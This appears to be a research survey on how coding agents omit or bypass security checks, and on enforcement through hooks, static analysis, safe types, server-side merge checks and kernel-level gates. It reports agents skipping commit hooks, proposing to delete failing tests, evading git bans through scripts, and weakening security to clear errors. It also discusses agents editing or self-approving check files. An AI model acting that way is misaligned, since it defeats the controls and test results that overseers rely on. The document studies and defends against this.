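After three of the agents had written vulnerable C or C++ code, the researchers also asked them, in separate conversations, whether the code contained any bugs and why they had written it that way. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, and in 76.5% they said they had followed similar code elsewhere. That explanation fits the experiment, in which changing the similar code changed the result, though a model's account of its own work can be wrong. The agents rarely volunteered a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of the cases where it wrote vulnerable code, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did.

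### What copying does to the odds

Copying code makes missing checks cluster, as in the earlier example of call sites built from templates. GPT-5.6 Sol's results indicate roughly how strong this effect is.

Suppose half of a company's projects contain secure code for an agent to copy, half contain insecure code, and the agent writes ten new pieces of code in each project. At GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates of 91% with secure examples and 42% with insecure ones, about 39% of the projects with secure examples would have ten secure pieces, and almost none of the others would, which makes about 19% overall. Applying the average success rate of 66.5% independently to every piece would give only 1.7% (0.665¹⁰ ≈ 0.017). On average, each project with secure examples would have about one insecure piece, and each of the others would have nearly six.

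These rates come from tasks chosen because someone had once made a mistake in them, so they are too pessimistic for ordinary code. The example also assumes that the agent always copies from the original code, but once a reviewer accepts an insecure piece, the next agent may copy that too. Sun and colleagues found that five neighbouring applications had a larger effect than one when agents were told to follow the existing style, but they tested only one round of work and did not measure whether projects get steadily worse.

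Copying can also help when the copied code includes the checks. If the company moved the sales team's tool onto `safe_ask` before giving agents more work, it would close a gap and leave agents one fewer bad example to copy. It would be wise to do this before copying spreads the omission to so many callers that a tool like PeX can no longer find it.

### Flaws in applications built almost entirely by AI

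Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for missing protections in software that people use. In *vibe coding*, a person describes an application in ordinary language and leaves most of the design and programming to AI. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had made at least 90% of the commits and written at least 90% of the code. All carried traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. The researchers then picked 200 at random from the web applications that were live on the internet. They used AI tools to search the code for flaws, and counted a flaw only if two of the researchers agreed that an attacker could exploit it.

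Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed flaw, and there were 1,186 confirmed flaws in total. The most common kind was a missing or incomplete access check, which affected 64% of the applications. Access checks control, for example, whether one customer can open another's records.

The study did not include applications written by people for comparison, so it cannot show that AI does worse. Deng and colleagues quote an OWASP figure of 3.74% for the share of applications with broken access control, but warn against comparing it directly with their own figure because the two come from different kinds of software and different methods. An audit of 200 small applications written by amateurs without AI might also have found many flaws.

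Two of the researchers read the code, comments and history around each flaw to work out how it arose. They identified eight causes, listed here with an example of each.

| Cause | Example | Share of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated the security requirement | A page displays outside data without making it safe | 55.5% |
| The agent designed for a demonstration | The browser stores login tokens in an easily reversed code | 14.7% |
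| A protection did not reach all the code | A new key check covers new routes but not 11 older ones | 9.3% |
| A repair weakened security | The agent adds a login with a built-in password to get around an error | 8.4% |
| The agent left a step to the user | The user publishes a database backup by accident | 6.1% |
| Nobody finished temporary code | The password check is still a "to do" note, so any password works | 4.2% |
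| The agent invented a technical detail | The code calls an encryption function that does not exist | 1.1% |
| The instructions were insecure | CLAUDE.md asks for a secret key to be hidden with a Caesar cipher | 0.8% |

In the largest category, the user did not ask for the protection and the agent did not add it, which describes the omission more than it explains it. The 110 flaws in the third row more closely resemble the choice between `safe_ask` and the provider's library. In some, an agent added a check to new code and left the old code as it was. In others, an agent wrote new code that skipped a check used throughout the rest of the application. The paper counts the two together, so it does not show how often agents bypassed an established check.

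The researchers then tested what might have prevented 70 of the flaws. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent to do the same job again, three times in each of eight set-ups. When GPT-5.6 Terra was given a short request, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. The researchers chose jobs that had already produced a flaw, so this figure is not a general rate of insecure code.

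Telling the agent that the code should be ready for production reduced the rate to 11.0%, and installing a set of security instructions reduced it to 11.9%. Asking the agent to review its changes (23.8%) or using a stronger model (26.2%) made little difference. A longer request with technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%, perhaps because the agent followed the details literally and used less judgement. In 90 of the 434 runs that brought back a flaw, the agent had acknowledged the risk but left the insecure code in place. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and set-up, three identical runs did not all have the same outcome, so one good run is weak evidence that an agent will include a check next time.

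### Lovable and row-level security

In many web applications, the browser sends requests to a server, which decides what to fetch from the database. Applications built with Lovable often had no such server. Instead, the browser directly queried a database hosted by Supabase, using a key that Supabase makes public by design. Anyone could copy one of these requests, change it to fetch the whole table and send it again. A check in the web page's code could not stop them, because they did not need to use the page.

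*Row-level security* puts the check inside the database. A developer switches it on for a table and writes a rule about who may read or change each row. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* gives an example for a table of user profiles, `user_id = auth.uid()`, which lets people read a row only if it carries their own user ID. The check is mandatory for ordinary users because the database applies the rule to all their queries, whichever page, app or script sends them. Administrators' accounts can bypass it.

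However, somebody still has to write the rule, and if nobody has switched on row-level security for a table, the public key may give access to the whole table. Moving the check into the database gives a developer or agent one place to forget it per table instead of one per query, but a single omission can then expose the table by every route.

*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that many Lovable applications had inadequate database rules. Palmer worked for Replit, which also offers a service for building applications with AI. In March 2025, he and a colleague ran a script on the home pages of 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase. It found 303 database addresses with inadequate rules in 170 projects (about 10%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys. The script did not log in or look beyond the home page, so it probably missed other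 addresses with inadequate rules.

Lovable added a security scan in April 2025. Palmer objected that it checked only whether a table had a rule, not whether the rule was right. In May he returned to Linkable, the site where he had first found the problem. Row-level security now appeared to work for logged-in users, but when he deleted the part of the request that showed he was logged in, he could read everything and add records, including one that marked an unpaid order as paid. The rule ran on every request but wrongly gave anonymous visitors access.

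Lovable disputes that this was a flaw in its product. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the official record, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and notes Lovable's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the application's data. But a customer who cannot program would have difficulty doing this and may not know that the rules exist.

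Wrong access rules remained a problem after the scan. In February 2026, technology entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities in an education app on Lovable, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. The app's access logic was reversed, so it let anonymous visitors in and blocked logged-in users. The app exposed 18,697 user records.

Platforms could reduce the harm from missing rules by turning on row-level security for every new table. PostgreSQL, the database system that Supabase uses, shows ordinary users no rows from a table that has row-level security on but no rules. An agent that forgot the rule would then produce an app with no data in it, and somebody would notice. The agent might fix the empty page with a rule that gives everyone access, much like the repairs that weakened security in the study by Deng and colleagues. A test for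 such a rule has to request another person's records, once as a logged-in user and once without logging in.

### Code that passes its tests without the protection

Programmers usually test whether a feature works, and a feature often works without its protection. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study by the compliance company Vanta, examines which protections models include when nobody mentions security. Three Claude models each wrote four programs, including a file-storage tool and a login service. Vanta scored the programs against its own checklist for SOC 2, a standard for auditing how companies protect data.

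The programs met between 47% and 88% of the requirements. The models did well when a protection was part of the usual way to write the code. For instance, they scrambled stored passwords without being asked, because login code normally does so. They also switched on encryption in a database configuration file, where it was one of the listed settings. But the file-storage tool needed four extra commands to secure the storage, and the models tended to omit them, which caused no error.

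When Vanta added one sentence to the prompt saying that the data was sensitive and SOC 2 applied, the scores rose to between 86% and 100%. Some protections were still missing, including support for multi-factor login. Vanta generated each program only once per prompt, so small differences between the scores mean little. Another auditor might also have written a different checklist. Even so, an agent is probably more likely to include a check that comes with the ordinary call than one that needs a separate call, such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

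Agents can omit a protection even when security is the purpose of the task. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security tasks to seven agent systems and confirmed 170 cases in which the code passed the available functional checks but was insecure. In 82 of these (48%), the agent left out a necessary protection. Most often it kept a dangerous command from the original code and made superficial changes around it, such as renaming variables.

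All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents do this. Several systems had a second agent to review the code, and in most of their failures the reviewer had let the flaw through. The researchers studied only confirmed failures and would not have counted flaws that a reviewer caught, so this does not show that the reviewers were useless.

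*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on finding and repairing such flaws in 353 software projects, built to work as intended but contain hidden vulnerabilities. An agent succeeded if its repair blocked the attacks and the software still worked. The best of the nine models succeeded on only 28.33% of the tasks. The agents that recognised flaws in their own C and C++ code in 69.9% of cases were reviewing a short piece they had just written and did not have to repair it, which is much easier than searching a whole project for an unknown number of flaws. A team is therefore better off asking for a review while the change is small than expecting a later search to find everything. Such a review still relies on the model's judgement, as do most proposed defences for vibe coding, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand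 and colleagues, 2026), a review of 142 studies.

### Measuring how often agents bypass a wrapper

None of these studies measures how often agents bypassed an available safe wrapper, and few researchers, if any, seem to have measured this. A protection could be missing because the project had no wrapper, because the agent missed an existing one, or because the agent found it and chose another route, and each cause would need a different remedy.

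*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar count for ordinary functions. The researchers gave agents 75 series of five programming tasks in established Python libraries. Each task described what the new code should do without naming the existing library functions that the reference solution used. The researchers recorded whether the agent read each of these functions and whether its finished code called it.

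Agents used between 49% and 76% of the library functions in the reference solutions, depending on the model and agent software. The share of relevant library code they read fell from 83.6% in the first task to 35.4% in the fifth. They also failed to reuse some functions they had looked at. They used only 67% to 86% of the suitable functions they had written in earlier tasks, although they had looked at nearly all of them and the instructions encouraged reuse. By the fifth task, half of the task series contained a rewritten copy of an existing function. The share of tests that the code passed hardly changed.

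How a team tells agents about a wrapper may affect whether they use it. For one combination of model and software, giving the agent a list of its earlier functions and encouraging it to use them raised their reuse from 30% to 68%. Giving it the full source code without the encouragement left reuse at 29%. But the agent with the list also explored less and used fewer of the library functions that weren't on the list. If a rules file lists only some of a project's safe functions, agents may be more likely to miss the rest.

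These figures cannot stand in for a bypass rate. An agent that rewrites an ordinary function usually creates only extra code to maintain, and it may have had a good reason. An experiment on safety wrappers could adapt the method as follows:

1. Prepare many projects that contain a wrapper such as `safe_ask`, and leave the provider's library and a working test key within the agent's reach.
2. Ask for features that need the language model, without naming the wrapper, and make sure that the functional tests pass by either route.
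3. Run the finished code against a fake model server, and count the requests that arrive without having gone through the wrapper.
4. Use the agent's log to separate the cases in which it never opened the wrapper's file from those in which it did.

Counting requests at the server is better than searching the code for the wrapper's name, because an agent might import `safe_ask` and still send some requests directly. The researchers could then vary one condition at a time. In some projects all the existing code would use the wrapper, and in others some of it would bypass the wrapper, as the sales team's tool does. Some projects would mention the wrapper in a rules file. The most informative projects might be those where the wrapper lacks a feature the task needs or rejects a prompt the task depends on.

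The experiment would need many projects. If an agent never bypassed the wrapper in 150 independent runs, the true bypass rate would probably be below 2%. But runs in the same project aren't independent, because the agent has the same examples to copy each time, so 150 runs in one well-kept project would be weak evidence of how it behaves in others.

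## Checks applied when code is written, built and merged

If a company can reject any code that bypasses `safe_ask`, it does not need to know how often programmers and agents write such code. It can check for a bypass at several points before the code joins the *main branch*, the shared version that the company releases. Some of these checks are *hooks*, programs that another tool runs automatically at a fixed point, such as just before a programmer saves a commit. The table lists the checks from weakest to strongest.

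| Check | Who can switch it off | What it misses | If it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the editor | The programmer | Code written outside that editor | Nothing changes, because it never blocked anything |
| Commit hook on the developer's machine | Anyone who uses that machine, including an agent | Commits from machines without the hook | A failing hook stops the commit, but a missing one lets it through |
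| Agent hook | Whoever can edit the agent's settings | Actions that its pattern does not match | The action usually goes ahead |
| Static analysis | Whoever runs it | Calls that the program chooses while running | The code goes ahead unless something requires a result |
| Safe types, with a ban on the unsafe call | Whoever controls the build and the list of exceptions | Ready-made libraries and code that evades the types | The program does not compile |
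| Required check on the server | The repository's administrators | Code that nobody merges | The merge stays blocked |

### Checks on the developer's machine

While a programmer is writing code, an editor could underline a direct call to the model provider and suggest `safe_ask`. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern, 2021) cites research suggesting that developers are less likely to fix a problem if a tool reports it after they have submitted the code. But programmers can ignore a warning, and a coding agent that edits files directly may never receive it.

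Git, the standard tool for recording changes to software, can run a commit hook on the developer's machine before it saves a commit, and the hook can reject the code. However, Git does not install a project's hooks when somebody downloads the repository, and it has a built-in option for skipping them.

Practitioners report that coding agents use this option. The software architect Chris Richardson describes one case in *Claude Code* (2025), an article on his website. Claude Code kept committing code that failed its tests, so he added a hook to block such commits. The agent regularly skipped the hook, and once proposed removing the test files the hook had flagged. Richardson gives no counts, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured how often agents skip local hooks.

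He then blocked the agent from using git's commit command and gave it a separate tool that made commits with the hook still on. After that, the agent tried to fix failing tests. But blocking one command may not block every way of using git. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) mentions reports of agents that got around a ban on git by using it from inside a script, and concludes that lists of allowed or forbidden commands are not secure.

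An agent hook runs inside the coding agent's software, which starts the hook whether or not the model requests it. *YUL* (2026) explains that when a hook blocks an action, the model receives the hook's message instead of the result and can try again. The message could include an instruction to use `safe_ask`.

Guides disagree about how far to rely on these hooks. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) calls them deterministic, while Agentic Software Engineering's *Hooks* says they are not and advises against using them to enforce mandatory policies. They disagree partly because they are describing different steps. The agent's software reliably starts a hook, but the hook has to finish its work to block anything. In Claude Code, a hook blocks an action by returning a particular exit code or an explicit denial. If it fails in another way, loses its network connection or times out, the agent carries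 on. A hook that relied on the company's screening service would therefore block nothing while that service was down.

Claude Code, Cursor and Codex use different formats for hooks, so a team that uses all three has to maintain three versions of each hook. The agent may also be able to change a hook's settings. According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, many developers let agents act without asking for approval and with the developer's full permissions.

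### Static analysis

A *static analyser* examines code without running it. It can search for flaws or for forbidden calls, and the second job is much easier.

To find a flaw, the analyser often has to trace where data came from, which may involve several programs and a database. Kern writes in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) that tools which look for defects after the fact find only a fraction of them and are often too slow to run before a commit. A developer of Trusted Types, a browser security feature, says in PortSwigger's *Internal deployment has nullified elusive, complex threat since 2019* that his team's data showed static analysis might miss more than 60% of one kind of web flaw.

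The analyser can find forbidden calls by listing every use of the provider's library outside the file that defines `safe_ask`, without deciding which uses are dangerous. PeX, which looked for missing permission checks in Linux, had to infer which functions needed a check because nobody had written this down. Here the company writes the rule itself. The analyser will reject some harmless calls, but the programmers who wrote them can switch to `safe_ask` or ask for an exception.

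An analyser that only prints a report is still a voluntary check. Its rule is binding only if the company rejects code that breaks it.

### Types that make the unsafe call fail to compile

Many programming languages give each value a *type*, such as number or text. The compiler, which turns the code into a finished program, rejects code that passes a value of the wrong type to a function. Google uses this check to prevent *SQL injection*. SQL is a language for sending commands to databases. If a program pastes a customer's name into a command, an attacker can enter SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. Programmers can prevent the attack by sending the name separately from the command, but they may forget.

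Kern (2025), in *Safe Coding*, describes a database function that does not accept ordinary text as a command. It accepts only a `TrustedSqlString`, and only special builder functions can create one. The builders take text that a programmer wrote into the source code, and do not take text that arrives while the program is running. In simplified form, the two ways of looking up a customer's orders are:

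```
query = TrustedSqlString("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?")
db.run(query, name)                                       // compiles

db.run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = " + name)   // does not compile
```

In the first version, the database puts the name where the question mark is and treats it only as data. The compiler rejects the second version because the programmer has joined the command and the name into ordinary text.

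The new type alone would be a voluntary check, because programmers could still call the underlying database function directly. Google therefore also runs an analyser that rejects direct uses of risky functions outside an approved list of files. Kern recommends that the error message point to the safe alternative, so that developers get the advice when they need it and don't have to remember it from a training course.

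The company could protect its language model in the same way. The function that contacts the model would accept only a `ScreenedPrompt`, which only the screening code could create, and the build would reject any other code that used the provider's library. The sales team's tool would not compile until somebody changed it to use the screen, though the screen could still miss a card number.

### Google's results

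The best evidence for this approach comes from Google's work on *cross-site scripting*, or XSS. In an XSS attack, an attacker's script runs in another person's session on a website, where it can read that person's data or act in their name. These attacks are possible when a programmer puts untrusted text into a page without making it safe.

In early 2018, Google made its compile-time checks mandatory for all its JavaScript code, and its repository does not accept code that fails to compile. Google automatically exempted existing violations to avoid stopping work on older products. According to Wang and colleagues, one product had ten reported flaws of the type they studied in the year before it adopted the approach, two in the year of adoption and one in the year after.

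These numbers are small, and the product's team was one of the first to follow the new rules strictly, so it may have been unusually careful. The company-wide figures are more convincing. This type of flaw made up a falling share of the serious vulnerabilities outsiders reported, and a growing share of the remaining cases came from old code that did not use the safe functions. A general improvement in security would probably have helped both old and new code.

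Kern wrote in 2024 that ten years earlier, each large application such as Gmail tended to have tens of XSS flaws a year. By 2024, all applications built on the protected frameworks had a combined total in the low single digits per year. In November 2025, Kern reported that hundreds of applications had together averaged less than one XSS report a year over the past several years. Hundreds of applications that used the safe database functions had gone more than a decade without a reported SQL injection.

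Google counted reported flaws, so some may remain undiscovered. But it pays outsiders to look for them and had spent millions of dollars on XSS reports by 2021, so the low number of reports is some evidence that these flaws are rare.

The same idea can be built into a programming language. Around 2019, Android's developers began to favour languages that prevent memory-safety flaws, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by such flaws fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Most of the existing code was still in the older languages, so the improvement did not depend on rewriting everything.

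The JavaScript checks caused little extra work. Google had more than a million JavaScript files, and by the end of 2020 fewer than 1% had an exemption. In the five months that Wang and colleagues studied, from October 2018, the security team received an average of fewer than eight exemption requests a week. Developers submitted roughly 10,000 changes a week involving JavaScript.

Other organisations might find it harder to apply such a check to all their code, because Google keeps its code in one repository, builds it with the same tools and requires somebody to review every change. A company whose sales and support teams had separate repositories would have to install the check in both and might forget one.

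### Required checks on the server

Suppose a commit hook and the company's server run the same script, which searches for direct calls to the model provider. On a laptop, the developer or agent controls git, the hook and the script, so they can skip the hook, and nothing in the commit will show that they did.

The server runs its own copy of the script and blocks the merge if a change fails, so it catches a direct call even when the developer skipped the hook. The company can confirm this by removing the hook from one laptop and trying to merge code that contains a forbidden call.

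The server's check is mandatory only if it covers every way to change the main branch and developers and agents cannot turn it off. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that a person send an agent's work to the server. If a team automates this step, the handbook recommends protecting the main branch and using credentials with limited permissions.

The server also has to test the exact version it merges. Otherwise, somebody could pass the test and then add a direct call to the model. Koch (2026) warns in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* that a correct test can be attached to the wrong commit, and proposes checking authorisation again immediately before the merge.

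If the server requires a passing result, a script that crashes will block the merge. The check can still fail open if the script treats its own errors as a pass, as the component in Gemini CLI did when it turned errors into approvals.

Even a perfect check on merging protects only the main branch. A programmer with a working key can call the model from an unmerged script on a laptop, and a coding agent might do the same while testing its work.

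### Turning a rules file into checks

Many teams have written their rules in English, and somebody has to turn them into programs before a server can enforce them. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, presents a tool that does much of this automatically. A language model first rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests. Models then sort the rules and write checks of four kinds:

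- **Command filters** block forbidden commands. The rules file for Microsoft's VS Code editor forbids `npm run compile`, so ContextCov puts its own small program where the system will look first for `npm`. This program blocks the forbidden command, explains why, and passes permitted commands to the real `npm`.
- **Code queries** search the structure of the code for forbidden patterns.
- **Dependency checks** map which parts of a program use which others and report links that the rules forbid.
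- **Reviews by a language model** cover rules that need judgement, such as a ban on changing another component's stored settings. They produce warnings and do not block anything.

Developers can read and edit the checks before using them. When a rule is ambiguous, ContextCov interprets it strictly. For example, the rule "Use pnpm" would block three competing tools everywhere, even if its author meant it for only one folder.

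Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 programming tasks from 12 Python projects. The tasks were older than rules files, so a language model wrote a rules file for each project from its documentation and settings. The coding agent OpenCode, running GPT-5.2, attempted every task with the rules in its prompt. It did so in three set-ups: with no feedback, with comments from a second model (Claude Opus 4.5), and with ContextCov's error messages. When it received feedback, it had up to five rounds to respond.

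| Set-up | Finished changes with no detected violation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 201 (67.0%) | 159 (53.0%) |
| Rules and a reviewing model | 151 (50.3%) | 157 (52.3%) |
| Rules and ContextCov | 265 (88.3%) | 172 (57.3%) |

ContextCov eliminated the detected violations of command and dependency rules, and the remaining violations all concerned code patterns. The reviewing model made compliance worse than it was with no reviewer. Sharma suggests that the model's comments misdirected the agent.

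The agent also solved slightly more tasks with ContextCov, although most of the gain came from two large projects. On pylint, a project with only six tasks, it solved three with the rules alone and none with ContextCov. Tasks took an average of 422 seconds with ContextCov and 328 seconds without feedback.

The compliance figures favour ContextCov because they were scored with its own checks. With ContextCov, the agent had up to five chances to satisfy those checks, while in the other set-ups the checks ran only after it had finished. The checks also raise false alarms. People reviewed 384 reported violations in the projects' existing code and judged about 83% to be genuine. This review could not reveal violations that the checks had missed.

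For a safety rule, how much the remaining 11.7% matters depends on what happens after a check fails. ContextCov detected a violation in each of those 35 changes, but the agent had not fixed it by the end. A server that required the same checks to pass would refuse all 35, which would delay the work. If nothing refused them, about one change in nine would break a rule. At that rate, if changes were independent, the chance of ten clean changes in a row would be only 29% (0.883¹⁰ ≈ 0.29).

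Undetected violations among the other 265 changes would be more worrying, because a server running these checks would accept them. The 88.3% also covers every kind of rule, including many about style, so it is not an estimate of compliance with any particular safety rule. A team that relied on ContextCov to enforce the use of `safe_ask` should read the generated check and test it with code that breaks the rule. It should also confirm that ContextCov has not grouped the rule with those that only produce warnings.

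### Code that the checks cannot catch

A program can choose at run time which function to call, for example by assembling the function's name from pieces of text, and an analyser that searches for the full name will miss the call. Programmers can also get around type checks. Java has features that let code change another component's private data, and TypeScript lets a programmer relabel a value as another type so that the compiler accepts it. Kern notes that a determined programmer could rebuild an attacker's text one approved letter at a time and turn it into a `TrustedSqlString`.

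He says this is not a significant problem at Google because such code looks so obviously wrong that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it. His approach and ContextCov are both meant only to prevent honest mistakes. Coding agents may not behave like Google's developers. Richardson's agent did not need to be malicious to skip his hook, since the hook was keeping it from finishing its task. An agent might bypass a compiler error for the same reason, and much of Google's record comes from before agents wrote a large share of code.

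Checks on the company's own source code can also miss a ready-made library that contacts the model provider directly. Google adds risky functions from widely used libraries to its banned list, but it can only add the ones it knows about. A network barrier could stop calls even from libraries nobody had examined.

### Exceptions and changes to the check itself

When a check blocks a release on deadline day, the quickest solution is often an exception. At Google, a team cannot grant its own exception. Security experts first make sure that no safe function would do the job, and they may ask for changes to the code. They then exempt the whole file, so a programmer might later add another unsafe call to it without triggering the check.

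Koch proposes exceptions that cover a specific case and expire after a set time. If the sales team received a two-week exception for its tool, the server would start refusing changes to that tool after two weeks unless somebody renewed the exception. This is inconvenient, but it keeps an emergency measure from becoming permanent simply because everyone forgot about it.

The list of exceptions, the checking script and the instructions for running it may all be files in the same repository, where an agent that has to get a change past the check could edit them. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) looked for one form of this in 711,923 file changes made by coding agents. Of these, 9,659 involved the automation that tests or releases software, and only 23 mentioned a tool that verifies digital signatures. None of the 23 removed or weakened the verification, and seven added verification. This is mildly reassuring,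 but with so few cases, the true rate of removal or weakening could be as high as 14%.

The owner of a repository described in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) requires agents to ask for approval before they edit any rule or check. An agent might break this written rule like any other, but a server can enforce it by refusing changes to those files until a designated person approves them. Koch would go further and keep the policy somewhere the agent cannot write to.

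The approval has to come from an account that the agent cannot use. If the agent works with the developer's full permissions, it may be able to approve its own change in the developer's name.

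## Checks that every action must pass at run time

A run-time gate examines each action when a program attempts it, whoever wrote the program. It can therefore stop a script that nobody merges or a library that contacts the model provider on its own, which a check on source code cannot do. In Dhuri's experiment, the gate blocked every forbidden request it received, but Dhuri had placed it between the agent and the services. A company has to arrange that placement itself. The third premise of the argument for mandatory checks is that designers can move the check to a point every route must cross. The fourth is that enough information is available at that point to decide correctly.

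### Closing the other routes

The simplest way to make a gate unavoidable is to give it the only credential, as in the first example, where a screening server holds the model's access key. This works only if no other key exists. A salesperson who opens a new account with the provider gets a new key, and requests made with it never reach the gate.

*The Agent Access Model*, an undated Cloudflare proposal by Silverlock, applies the idea to AI agents. When an agent starts a task, a service issues a credential that covers only that task and expires when the task ends. Using the credential also requires a second key, which stays in the *harness*, the software that carries out the model's tool calls. The model never receives this key, so an attacker who tricks the model into revealing the credential cannot use it elsewhere.

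*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) simulates an agent that hands part of its task to a second agent, which an attacker controls. If the first agent passes on its own broad credential, the attacker can take all 8,100 actions in the simulated company. If a broker instead issues a narrow credential for the delegated part only, the attacker can take an average of 1.5. That figure is just the average size of the delegated tasks in the simulation, so a real company's result would depend on how narrowly it defined its tasks, and the attacker could still misuse the actions the credential allowed. The broker accepted none of 200,000 forged credentials, but it did accept a stolen one when the attacker could also impersonate the agent it belonged to. Both researchers work for a company that sells this kind of protection.

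A company can also restrict its network so that its programs can connect only to the gate. The salesperson's new key would then be useless on the company's computers, and a library that tried to contact the provider directly would fail. But network controls usually reveal only where a request is going, not what it contains, as Silverlock notes. They can force traffic through the gate, but the gate still has to check the contents.

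The protected service can also enforce its own rules. Databases do this with row-level security, and AI providers do it with filters that run on every request to a model. Callers then get the same result whichever entry point they use, but the company can write such rules only for services it controls.

Finally, the operating system can block an action. Programs ordinarily have to go through its kernel to open a connection or write a file, so the kernel can block even actions that never cross the network, such as leaving a file in a shared folder for another program to act on.

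### A ranking from wrapper to kernel

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) built a gate called SoundGate and compared several ways of forcing an agent's tools to use it. Before a tool sends an email or takes a payment, its wrapper submits the action to SoundGate, which runs as a separate program. SoundGate releases the action, holds it until a person decides, or refuses it. Khan put the gate outside the agent frameworks because the approval features in five popular ones did not stop every action they appeared to cover.

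Khan proved that a model of SoundGate's decision logic follows its rules. For example, the model never releases an action that somebody has rejected. The proofs do not apply to actions that a tool never submits to SoundGate. The table shows how well each method prevents such actions, starting with the weakest. The method in the last row supplements the network methods.

| Method | What it covers | What it misses | If a programmer forgets the wrapper |
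|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper alone | Every tool that programmers wrap | Any tool they forget | The action goes ahead |
| Wrapper and static linter | Direct calls to functions on the linter's list | Functions chosen at run time, and code inside libraries | The linter may report it, or the action goes ahead |
| Isolated network | All network traffic from the tool | Files, shared memory and messages to programs on the same computer | The connection fails with an error |
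| Kernel filter on connections | Attempts to contact any address except the gate's | The same local channels | The connection fails with an error |
| Kernel limits on local channels | Files, shared memory and local messages | Any channel the settings leave open | The attempt fails with an error |

Khan recommends the kernel filter where the computer supports it, because it doesn't require a separate network for each tool. Wrappers and a linter are the fallback when neither kind of network control is available.

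The last column matters most for the problem of forgotten checks. Suppose a programmer adds a tool that issues refunds and forgets to wrap it. With wrappers alone, the tool contacts the payment company directly and the refund goes through. SoundGate has no record of it, so the programmer may not notice the missing wrapper until a refund goes wrong. On an isolated network, the kernel returns the error "Network is unreachable" the first time the tool tries to contact the payment company, and the programmer discovers the missing wrapper while working out why refunds fail.

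This helps even if programmers forget the wrapper as often as before, because the tool no longer works without it. But the company should confine its test computers in the same way. Otherwise the refund tool will pass its tests on an open network and fail only after release.

Khan ran SoundGate with five agent frameworks on a network where the gate was the only reachable destination. Approved actions still went through, and the kernel blocked an unwrapped tool's attempt to connect elsewhere. The frameworks followed scripts instead of calling a live model. An agent that uses a hosted model would also need a route to the provider, and the company would have to put a gate on that route too.

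In another test, an unwrapped tool tried to write a file, contact a program on the same computer and create shared memory. The kernel's limits blocked all three attempts, which succeeded without them. Many useful tools need to write files, so Khan also tested a more precise Linux feature that let the tool write only in its own folder.

These methods work on Linux, and Khan did not build equivalents for other operating systems. They assume that the tool cannot gain administrator privileges or exploit a flaw in the kernel. Within those limits, the third premise holds up well for a company that runs its own agents. Such a company can force network actions through a gate with existing technology and cover local actions with more work.

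### Delay and effort

The delay is small for most actions that need a gate. On Khan's workstation, a request to a gate on the same computer typically took about 53 microseconds, which would add roughly 0.03% to a payment that takes 200 milliseconds. If the gate saves each decision to disk before answering, so that a crash cannot erase it, the typical delay is about 7 to 11 milliseconds. This delay would be noticeable in very fast operations, but not in an agent that spends seconds waiting for its model.

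Khan also gave GPT-4o 20 customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, with and without the gate. The agent's requests to change data were approved automatically and immediately, which added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per request to tasks lasting 30 to 40 seconds. SoundGate wrongly refused none of the 20 requests. The agent did better with the gate in three tasks and better without it in five. Khan attributes these differences to randomness in the models, which is reasonable because the gate refused nothing, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a modest drop in success caused by the gate. If a person had to approve the requests, the delay would be much longer.

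The wrapper took 22 lines of Python. Khan thinks the main difficulty is finding every tool in a large program that needs it. Confinement makes this easier, since an overlooked tool will fail when it tries to use the network.

### Where to put the gate

A gate also needs information about the actions it checks, and its placement determines how much it gets. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a common specification for gates on AI agents and compares four placements.

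| Placement | What the company must control | How hard it is to bypass | Information it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | The network | Hard | Tool calls, their arguments and the results, but the user's request only if somebody passes it on |
| SDK, meaning code inside the agent's program | The agent's code | Moderately hard | The user's request, the conversation and earlier actions |
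| Kernel | The computer | Very hard | Low-level operations, such as opening a file or connection |
| Hook inside a vendor's service | Only its own policy | Depends on the vendor | Whatever the vendor supplies |

Among the three placements a company can run itself, the more information a check has, the easier it is to bypass. A check in the SDK can compare an email with what the user asked for, but a programmer may add a tool that doesn't go through the check. The kernel can block every connection to a forbidden address, but it cannot distinguish a meeting reminder from a list of customers when a program sends them over an encrypted connection to a permitted address.

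Errico therefore recommends combining them. A gateway or SDK makes the detailed decisions, and the kernel blocks a short list of never-acceptable actions. Silverlock similarly proposes checks in both the harness and the network, so that a request that exploits a bug in the harness still has to pass the network's rules. In Khan's design, by contrast, the kernel does not evaluate the action and only ensures that the tool can't send it anywhere except the gate.

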